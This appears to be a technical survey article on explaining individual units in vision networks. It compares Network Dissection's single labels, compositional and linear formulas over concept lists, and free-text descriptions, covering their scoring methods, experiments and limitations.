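# Free-text descriptions and one-hot concept vectors as explanations of units in vision networks

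## What a unit explanation is and the forms it can take

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes thousands of intermediate numbers, layer after layer, to produce an output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a lizard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to find out what individual intermediate numbers represent. One may be high whenever the image contains a dog, another when it contains stripes of any kind, and others may be high for something that has no obvious name. A unit explanation describes what one of these numbers represents, in words or something close to words.

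Unit explanations come in two main forms. Researchers can pick the best-fitting concept from a fixed list, or they can have a person or a language model write a phrase for the unit without a list. Logical formulas and weighted sums over listed concepts fall between the two. A wrong explanation in any of these forms can do harm. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model whose pneumonia diagnosis seems to rest on a neuron for lung opacity, when the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A clinician who believes the label will trust the diagnosis on false grounds.

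### Units and their activations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any smaller part of a network that can have its own meaning and that gives a single number for each input. The simplest example is one neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, the unit is usually a channel, which produces a grid of numbers, one for each position. Researchers then pool the grid into one number. The labelling method in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) takes the mean, though any function from a grid to a number would work. Pooling discards where in the image the channel was active, so some methods skip it and compare the grid with the image pixel by pixel.

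A unit can be something not built into the network, such as a weighted combination of neurons (a direction in the space of a layer's activations) or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to split a layer's activations into separate, more interpretable components. Oikarinen and colleagues' definition excludes attention heads because a head does not output a single number.

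To see what a unit does, researchers run every image in a probing dataset through the network and record the unit's activation for each one. These values form the unit's activation vector. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so each unit's vector has 50,000 entries. Many scores require a yes or no for each image, so researchers often also set a threshold and count, for example, the top 5% of activations as "active".

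In an example, Oikarinen and colleagues use a probing dataset of six images, in this order: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. Their hypothetical unit is active only on pets, so its activations after thresholding are (1,1,1,0,0,0).

### What the explanation claims

The unit is a function from images to numbers, and an explanation of its inputs is a human-readable approximation of that function. Labeling the unit "pet" therefore means claiming that it is active on the first three images and inactive on the last three. "Animal" correctly describes every image that activates the unit, but it is still a wrong explanation because it also predicts activity on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Dog" is wrong because it predicts no activity on the cat. The three active images are enough to reveal the mistake in "dog", but finding the mistake in "animal" requires looking at the inactive images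 too.

How thoroughly the claim can be tested depends on the probing dataset. Without the last three images, "pet" and "animal" would give the same predictions. Adding an image of a rabbit would distinguish "pet" from "dog or cat", which give identical predictions on the current images.

An explanation can also describe how changing a unit's activation changes the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues call these explanations output-based and treat them as a separate problem that may need its own methods. They describe most existing work as input-based.

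### From a list entry to a claim about images

Choosing "pet" from the concept set (dog, cat, pet, animal) is equivalent to giving the one-hot concept vector (0,0,1,0), which has a 1 for the chosen concept and a 0 for each of the others. "One-hot" is a general machine-learning term that authors in this field seldom use. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "predefined vocabularies", and *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) uses "fixed, pre-defined concept inventory".

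The one-hot vector has no information about images in it. That information sits in a table with a row for each concept and a column for each image:

| Concept | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the one-hot vector (0,0,1,0) by this table gives the row for "pet", (1,1,1,0,0,0). This row is the concept's presence vector. It has one entry per image, which indicates whether the concept is in that image or how probable it is that it is there. Here the presence vector equals the unit's thresholded activations, so "pet" is a perfect explanation. The two vectors are easy to confuse, but adding a concept to the list lengthens the one-hot vector, while adding an image to the probing dataset lengthens the presence vector.

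Oikarinen and colleagues call the presence vector a "concept activation vector", but that name already had another meaning. In the earlier sense, described in the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), it is a direction in a layer's activation space, obtained by training a classifier to distinguish images with a concept from images without it. That vector has one entry for each neuron in the layer, so it differs from both vectors above.

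*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) uses the same kind of table but allows several entries of the concept vector to be nonzero, and it treats a single text label as a weighted sum of length one. In the small example, the weights (1,1,0,0) add the rows for "dog" and "cat" to give (1,1,1,0,0,0). The formula "dog OR cat" and the label "pet" give the same values for these six images, but the three explanations would differ on others. A photograph with both a dog and a cat gets a 2 from the weighted sum and a 1 from the formula, and a photograph of a rabbit gets a 1 only from "pet".

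The explanation therefore can't be recovered from the presence vector. The two kinds of vector also support different comparisons. Any two distinct one-hot vectors differ in exactly two places, so "pet" is as far from "dog" as from "animal". One-hot vectors are useful for counting how many units in a layer got the label "dog" and checking whether another network has more. Presence vectors can be used to measure how similar two explanations are. Those for "pet" and "dog" agree on five of the six images, while those for "pet" and "animal" agree on only three.

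### Free text and the need for a concept source

A free-text description is a phrase or sentence that a person or model writes for a unit without being limited to a concept set. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the MILAN method, opens with a unit in a scene-classification network that is active on grass near animals but inactive on grass without animals nearby. A concept set that lists "grass" and "animal" separately has no single entry for this. Someone could add "grass near animals", but only after noticing that a unit responds to it.

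Free-text descriptions take more work to check than concepts from a labelled list. If "pet" comes from a list of concepts that people have already labelled in the images, its presence vector is already a row in the table. "Grass near animals" has no such row, so scoring it first requires a judgement, for each image, of whether the phrase applies. Whatever supplies these judgements is called the concept source, and researchers have used four kinds.

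Human labels are the oldest form of unit explanation. They cover only the concepts that annotators set out to mark, and Lee and colleagues point out that a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images is hard to obtain.

A vision-language model can replace the annotators. CLIP, the best-known of these models, places images and texts in one vector space, where the closeness of two vectors measures how well a text matches an image. Oikarinen and Weng use a related model, SigLIP. They take the inner product of the text and image vectors, scale and shift it with two constants, and map the result to the range from 0 to 1. They fit the constants on ImageNet labels so that the output behaves like the probability that the concept is in the picture. Each concept gets a separate probability because one photograph usually contains several things, which a model would handle badly if its probabilities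 had to sum to 1 across concepts.

Researchers can also ask people whether each new description fits an image, and use the share of raters who say yes as that image's entry in the presence vector. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) stress that the presence vector may then require paid human judgements on every image, while the activation vector takes only one pass through the network.

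The remaining option is to generate images from the text. Images that a text-to-image model produces from the description get the label 1, and images from an existing dataset get the label 0, on the assumption that they do not contain the concept. This concept source also changes the probing dataset.

However, a listed concept does not always come with labels. CLIP-Dissect can use a list of 20,000 common English words, and nobody has labelled a probing dataset for all of them, so a vision-language model fills in the table instead. With a list, the table can still be filled once and then used for every unit in the network, whereas each new free-text description needs a new row.

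### Kinds of output, and two further choices

Much of the difficulty with one-hot vectors comes from polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. The MILAN paper mentions one that is active on dog faces and on cupcakes. A one-hot vector can name only one of these concepts unless the concept list has an entry for the pair. Oikarinen and colleagues note that people commonly model such a unit as an OR over its concepts.

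Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, sort the text that explanation methods produce into three sets: individual concepts, logical combinations of concepts, and open-ended natural language. These sets overlap. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* treats a single concept as the shortest possible logical formula, and free text can also have logical structure. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a language model that has run experiments on a unit is instructed to finish with a description and a label, and to join the concepts with a logical "OR" if the unit is selective for more than one. Weighted sums don't fit into any of the three sets, since a logical formula cannot express that one concept drives the unit twice as hard as another.

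CLIP-Dissect is hard to classify. In their overview of methods, Kopf and colleagues describe its output as "open-vocabulary", like MILAN's. In their appendix, they group it with methods that return individual concepts, including Network Dissection, which picks from a labelled list. Both descriptions are reasonable. The concept source is open, since CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled images and accepts any list of words, but the possible outputs are limited to the words on the chosen list.

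Yan and colleagues give a formula that keeps such things apart. With f for the unit, C for the set of candidate explanations and c for one member of it, a method returns

ĉ = arg max sim(f, c), taken over all c in C.

C is the space of possible explanations. The concept source determines c, which Yan and colleagues define as a function that takes an image and returns a probability between 0 and 1. The score, sim, measures how well the unit and the concept agree. The designer of a method has to choose all three, and can choose each independently. The table shows what several methods use when searching for an explanation.

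| Method | Possible explanations | Concept source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | one listed concept | human pixel labels | IoU |
| Compositional Explanations | logical formulas | human pixel labels | IoU |
| INVERT | logical formulas | human image labels | AUC |
| CLIP-Dissect | one listed concept | CLIP | mutual information |
| Linear Explanations (Label) | weighted sums | human image labels | squared error |
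| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | weighted sums | SigLIP | squared error |
| MILAN | free text | captioning model | mutual information |

IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap between where the unit is active and where the concept is present, divided by everything that either covers. AUC is the chance that the unit is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it. The mutual-information scores are higher when a text fits the unit's most activating images better than it fits images, or units, in general.

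Some neighbouring rows differ in only one respect, so a difference in quality between them has a fairly clear cause. Compositional Explanations uses the same labels and score as Network Dissection but enlarges the set of possible answers, and the two versions of Linear Explanations differ only in the source. Network Dissection and MILAN differ in every column, so if one did better, we could not tell from that alone whether the set of possible answers, the labels or the score was responsible.

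The score used to find an explanation can also differ from the score used to evaluate it. For example, a researcher can choose the label with the highest IoU and then test it by correlation, using a different concept source. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the test images should be different from those used to find the explanation.

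## Network Dissection: one concept from a labelled list

Network Dissection gives each unit at most one concept from a fixed list, the concept whose location in the images best matches where the unit is active. Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed the method in *Network Dissection* (2017) to measure how interpretable a whole network is, which they define as how well its units align with human concepts. They use the term "one-hot-encoding" for an ideal layer in which every unit matches exactly one concept, but the labels the method gives to units are also one-hot.

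### The Broden dataset

The list comes from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
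| scene | 468 | 38 |
| object | 584 | 491 |
| part | 234 | 854 |
| material | 32 | 1,703 |
| texture | 47 | 140 |
| colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, gives a total of 1,197 concepts. The totals probably differ because some words belong to more than one category.

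A pixel in Broden can have several labels. One that the source collection marks as "left front cat leg" gets "cat", "leg" and a colour such as "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, removed positional words such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general synonyms (such as "machine" for "car") and kept only labels with at least 10 images. These decisions limit in advance the labels the method can give a unit, so no unit can be labelled "left leg", for example.

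### From activations to a label

The units are convolutional channels, and the method does not pool their activations. The procedure for a unit k is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations for each.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each unit has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image's label mask, using bilinear interpolation to fill in the values between grid points. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask, M_k(x), for image x.
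4. Compare this mask with L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c, for every concept on the list.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04. Otherwise, leave the unit without a label.

The IoU for unit k and concept c is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images. Only images with at least one label from the same category as c count. Otherwise, a texture unit would lose points for being active on a textured wall in a photograph that nobody had labelled for texture.

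Suppose the probing dataset has three images of 1,000 pixels each. The unit is active on 15 of the 3,000 pixels, or 0.5%. Dogs cover 30 pixels, and 9 of the unit's active pixels are on a dog. The union is 15 + 30 − 9 = 36 pixels, so the IoU for "dog" is 9/36 = 0.25. Grass covers 135 pixels and contains the other 6 active pixels, so its IoU is 6/(15 + 135 − 6) = 6/144, or about 0.042. Both concepts pass the cut-off, but the unit gets only the label "dog", which has the higher IoU.

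The cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because the threshold makes high scores difficult. Every pixel has a colour label, so a colour can cover a fifth of all pixels. A unit can then score at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 for that colour, even if it is active on nothing else. Scores for rare concepts are also limited. If a concept covers 0.01% of the pixels, at least 98% of the unit's active pixels must lie outside it, so the IoU can't exceed 0.02.

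The choice of threshold therefore affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues varied it and found that looser thresholds gave more units generic labels such as colours and textures. At the 0.5% threshold, one of their units responds selectively to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both is "brown". They chose the tight threshold to find specific concepts.

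### Counting concepts across networks

Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by counting its "unique detectors", the distinct concepts that at least one unit matches with an IoU above 0.04, so ten units labelled "dog" add one to the count.

They compared networks with different architectures, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of scene photographs. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which came second. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene consists of many objects and recognizing them helps to classify it.

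The training task also affected which kinds of concept the units detected. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to black-and-white images, had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour.

The ranking of architectures partly reflects size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues list this among the biases of their method. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first instead of ResNet. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units also produced more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

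A shared list also lets researchers follow one unit over time. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places and found that 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. One-hot vectors can show that the other 117 changed, but not how much, so they had to compare the old and new concepts in another way. They judged that 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture, 18 similar colours and 13 a similar type of object. The remaining 8 had no clear similarity.

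These comparisons only work if every network gets the same list and the same cut-off. Splitting "dog" into breeds could turn one unique detector into several without any change in the network, and lowering the cut-off would add detectors in every network. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the counts but not the order of the networks, so the rankings are more reliable than the counts. Broden's concepts were fixed before the experiment, but with free-text descriptions someone would still have to decide whether "dogs" and "canine faces" are one concept or two.

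In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues kept the 0.04 cut-off but used 1,825 concepts, a threshold at the top 1% of activations, and a segmentation model instead of human labels. They also divided each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, which brought back some of the positional distinctions that Broden had removed. In a VGG-16 network trained on Places, the units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The counts for these two layers can be compared with each other, but not with those from 2017.

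The same study shows that a unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. One unit had an IoU of only 0.09 for "airplane", but thresholding its activation separated airplanes from other ImageNet classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Oikarinen and colleagues later tested whether IoU is a sound score.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues also used the count to test whether individual units are the right things to label. Earlier work had found that random combinations of units looked just as interpretable as single units. If so, a label on a single unit would not set that unit apart, because almost any direction in the layer's activation space would match some concept.

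To test this, Network Dissection applied a random rotation, Q, to the space of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information. If the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to this layer and g is the rest, then undoing the rotation before applying g gives g(QᵀQf(x)), which is the same output.

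The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations led to smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on Places and ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. After they retrained the layers above the rotated one, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after retraining without a rotation. Two networks can therefore be about equally good at a task while one has far more units that match a listed concept.

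This is good evidence that training aligns concepts with single units more than with random directions, at least in these networks. However, the count includes only matches to a single concept. A unit that responds to three listed concepts may score poorly on each, even though a longer explanation could describe it well.

### Asking people whether the labels fit

Bau and colleagues also ran a check that did not depend on IoU, using crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raters saw 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on Places, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of those regions.

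Some of the phrases were Network Dissection labels, and others were free-text descriptions that people had written for an earlier study after looking at each unit's top image patches. The raters didn't know which was which. Bau and colleagues compared the two only for interpretable units, and they counted a unit as interpretable only if raters had already accepted its human-written description. "conv1" is the lowest convolutional layer and "conv5" is the highest.

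| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The human descriptions did better in every layer, with the largest gap in conv1 and the smallest in conv2 and conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the conv1 result to the list, writing that Broden's colour and texture concepts match good interpretations for only a minority of units in that layer. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown supports this, since 55 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1 detected colours or textures. By conv5, 114 of the 194 interpretable units detected objects.

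Texture units were still poorly labelled in higher layers, however. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of Network Dissection's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 90% of the human descriptions for object units and 96% for texture units. Sometimes the label and the human description captured different aspects of the same images. For example, Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines".

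The comparison favours the human descriptions somewhat, because it leaves out every unit whose human description failed the first round. Raters could also accept labels that are too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets, because all 15 images they see activate the unit strongly.

### When the right concept is not on the list

The most basic objection is that the right concept may not be in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. Adding concepts is laborious because, as Kopf and colleagues point out, the method needs images labelled pixel by pixel. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, notes more generally that every method based on a dataset depends on the diversity of the dataset's examples and the quality of its labels.

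The list also limits how specific a label can be. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools covers a small part of the chair pixels. Zhou and colleagues note that its IoU for "chair" may be too low for it to count as a detector, although it responds to something definite. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* addresses part of this problem by combining Broden concepts into logical formulas.

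More images don't solve the problem of a missing concept. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r,

where ĉ is the concept that scores best on the probing dataset and c* is the one that would score best on the whole distribution from which the images come. The error r shrinks as the probing dataset grows and increases slowly with the length of the list. But c* is only the best concept on the list. If the list has no good concept for the unit, the theorem guarantees only that the method picks something close to the best of the bad ones.

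When a fixed list lacks a unit's concept, the failure is often visible. Bau and colleagues say that a unit whose concept is missing from Broden will not score well, so it will often fall below 0.04 and get no label. Researchers can count these units and inspect them by hand. This works for "the corner of a room" if nothing on the list overlaps with it much. The failure is harder to notice when a listed concept overlaps just enough to pass, as "crosswalk" did for the unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines". A missing label is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the list is too short, the concept is too narrow or the unit has no clear meaning.

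### Changing the probing dataset

A label that passes the cut-off can also depend heavily on the images used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet18 scene classifier, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are parts of Broden. In the final layer before the classifier's output, 123 units got a label from each dataset. The two labels were very different for 60 of these units according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix.

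| Unit | ADE20k label (IoU) | Pascal label (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the first two pairs as the same or similar concepts and the other three as entirely different. All ten labels pass the 0.04 cut-off, so someone who used only one dataset would see no sign of a problem.

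The units might be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different part of what they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this as the general explanation because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both concepts. They may have rejected it too quickly, because a concept can be much rarer in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. If horses are just as scarce in ADE20k, a unit that responds to both horses and pool tables could get a low score for "horse" there because few of its active pixels can fall on a horse.

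The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of changing the images from that of changing the concept list, since the two datasets differ in both. It still shows that a label from one probing dataset can't be assumed to hold on another. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data.

Yan and colleagues tested a milder change by drawing 100 random resamples from one probing dataset, labelling units of a ResNet-50 on each, and recording how often the labels stayed the same. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, possibly because Network Dissection uses the location of each concept in the image. But every resample comes from the same collection of images, so a unit could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 and still be labelled "horse" on Pascal.

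### Confirming labels on new images

A more demanding check is to find new images of the concept and see whether the unit responds to them. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) did this for the 64 units of a dense layer in an InceptionV3 network. They had trained the network on ten scene categories from SUN2012, a collection of scene photographs with labelled objects.

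Concept Induction also draws on a fixed vocabulary, a concept hierarchy based on Wikipedia. For each unit, it compares images that produce at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation with images that produce at most 20%. A program searches for a concept, or a combination of concepts, that applies to the first group and not to the second. Each candidate's score, called coverage, is the share of images in the two groups that it classifies correctly.

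Sen Sarma and colleagues checked each label by searching Google for it and retrieving up to 100 images. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of the images in a test portion activated the unit, which happened for 32 of the 64 units. They used the remaining fifth of the images to test statistically whether the unit was more active on images for its own label than on images for other labels, and 29 of the 32 units passed.

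Testing on the new images guards against labels that hold only in the original dataset and requires no pixel labels, but it does not show that a label is complete. A unit labelled "crosswalk" had a median activation of 3.20 on crosswalk images and 0.00 on the others, so the label seems to account for most of the unit's activity. A unit labelled "fence" also passed both checks, but its medians were 3.07 on fence images and 1.61 on the others, so it responds to much besides fences.

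An earlier study confirmed 19 units on ADE20K with the same procedure. Sen Sarma and colleagues take the 32 units confirmed on SUN2012 as evidence that the method transfers to a new dataset. The increase is harder to interpret because the earlier study also used a different network, ResNet50V2.

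## Compositional and linear explanations: several concepts from a list

A single label poorly describes a unit like the one labelled "fence", which also responded to many images without fences. An explanation can instead combine several concepts from the list. Compositional explanations join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, while linear explanations add them up with weights. Researchers can compute the predictions of either kind from the table of concepts and images, without making new judgements about each image.

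### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas introduced this approach in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, and they kept Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold and its IoU score. Their list had 1,105 Broden concepts that occur in the ADE20k images. Such a list allows about 12 billion formulas with three concepts, far too many to score, so they used beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step:

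1. Score every single concept by IoU and keep the best 10.
2. Extend each of these with every concept on the list, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the best 10 again, and repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

A formula's mask combines its concepts' masks pixel by pixel. The explanation for unit 483 is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so its mask contains every pixel labelled as water or river except the blue ones. Network Dissection could only label this unit with one concept, such as "water", which would wrongly predict activity on blue water.

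Longer formulas can also correct a label that is too narrow. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.12 and suggests that the unit responds to sports fields in general. The ten-concept formula lists eight kinds of sports ground, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.17.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged 40 units (31%) to be polysemantic and the other 88 to have learned a meaningful combination. For 50 of the 88, the listed words were clearly related, such as several kinds of tower. Another 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept, like the unit for water that is not blue.

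The remaining 28 responded to something visually coherent that the words did not name. The formula for one of them was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden doesn't list as a concept. To get from the formula to "vertical rails", a reader has to look at the images and think of the phrase, which amounts to writing a free-text description. The formula alone would also miss vertical rails on other objects.

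### When a longer formula explains more

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. This 68% increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula allowed ten concepts can still use only one, so the best available score can't fall as the limit rises. The search also maximized the same IoU that is reported.

A bit of algebra shows how easily a formula can gain from an extra concept. Let A be the number of pixels where the unit is active, I the number of those that the formula covers, and E the number of pixels that the formula covers but where the unit is inactive. Then

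IoU = I / (A + E).

Suppose we use OR to add a concept that doesn't overlap with the existing formula and covers i active pixels and e inactive ones. The new IoU is (I + i)/(A + E + e), so the IoU rises if i/e is greater than the old IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, the unit only has to be active on about 6% of the new concept's pixels. That is around 11 times the 0.5% expected by chance, so the concept probably has some connection to the unit. But the longer formula also predicts activity on the other 94% of the concept's pixels.

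La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, use a more detailed version of this breakdown to search for formulas. They note that the maximum IoU would converge to 1 if formulas could be any length. In practice the labels limit the IoU, because no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels. Still, a long enough formula can fit much of a unit's activity without helping a reader understand what the unit does.

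La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, compared single labels with three-concept formulas on several measures. Mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of the unit's active pixels that the explanation covered rose only from 0.14 to 0.15. They attribute the higher IoU to the formulas' greater length and recommend reporting several measures together.

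One of these measures is detection accuracy, the share of the explanation's pixels where the unit is active. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, propose using it to decide when to stop adding concepts, which removes the need to choose a maximum length. It is stricter than IoU about concepts joined with OR. If concepts A and B don't overlap, the detection accuracy of "A OR B" lies between those of A and B, so adding a concept for which the unit is mostly inactive lowers the score.

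Better evidence comes from predictions that the search did not optimize. Mu and Andreas looked for units that contributed strongly to a scene class and edited images according to the units' formulas. One unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's prediction to "clean room". Someone who knew only one of the unit's concepts might never have tried this. Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto". But these examples are hand-picked, and the blue water also caused networks they had not examined to misclassify the image, so the error may reveal more about the training data than about one unit.

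Part of a formula may have no evidence behind it. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to describe a unit that responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms. The data can't test that restriction because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. Of the two concepts, only flowers appear there, so the formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has exactly the same IoU without placing any restriction on ball pits.

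Beam search produced the first version because it can't go back and insert an exclusion earlier in the formula. La Rosa and Gilpin built an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The loss in IoU was small. For the ResNet units where the two methods disagreed, the average was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best formulas. Beam search therefore gets close to the highest IoU but is less reliable at finding the best formula, which matters more to someone reading the explanations than to someone averaging their IoU.

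### Comparing formulas by name

Longer formulas also make it harder to count units by concept, as Network Dissection does with its unique detectors. Mu and Andreas measured how often two units in the ResNet-18 got the same explanation:

| Maximum length | Units per distinct explanation | Explanations that occur only once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

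When each unit gets a single label, 15 units are labeled "pool table". When explanations combine three concepts, the most common one, "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", applies to only four units. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of how specialized the units are. That may be partly right, but longer formulas also have more ways to differ by one minor concept. For example, exact matching treats the repeated formulas "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" as unrelated, although both describe bathroom fixtures.

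Comparing only the concepts and ignoring how they are joined would recover some of these matches but lose information. For example, "(table OR sink) AND white" and "(white AND table) OR sink" contain the same three concepts, but only the second applies to a steel sink. A vector with a 1 for each concept is the same for both. A formula's presence vector can still be compared with any other, as long as both use the same images and labels.

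### Formulas for lower activations

The formulas so far describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest. They used a clustering algorithm to divide a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, then found a three-concept formula for each range. The table gives results for the last layer of a ResNet-18.

| Activations explained | Mean IoU | Units with a default label |
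|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has by far the highest IoU, but its formulas are the least informative. They are typically unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got formulas like these for every range. They therefore call these formulas default labels, which the search returns when a unit's activity has no particular pattern.

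The lowest range covers many more pixels than the highest, so a formula made of common colours can have a high IoU with it without describing anything the network has learned. A score of 0.27 in one range can therefore be weaker evidence of learning than 0.09 in another. Running the same method on an untrained network shows how high a score can be without any learning.

The middle ranges contained new information. Unit 455 responded to streets in every range, in more specific settings as its activation increased. The concepts for unit 368 changed from range to range and included windmills, closets and amusement parks. After inspecting 128 units, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% to be polysemantic across the whole activation range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found at the highest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective, but the difference is large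 enough to suggest that many units with a clear label at the highest activations respond to other concepts at lower ones.

The drawback is that the explanation has five formulas with up to 15 concepts in total. Oikarinen and Weng object that this is hard to understand because the concepts interact in complicated ways.

### Letting the user choose the concepts

Formulas can't make up for a list that lacks the relevant concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user write the list. CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary text, then assigns each pixel to the concept that fits it best. The search stays the same, with five activation ranges and up to three concepts per formula. The user can also supply several lists, for example one for whole objects and one for their parts, and each pixel then gets a concept from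 every list.

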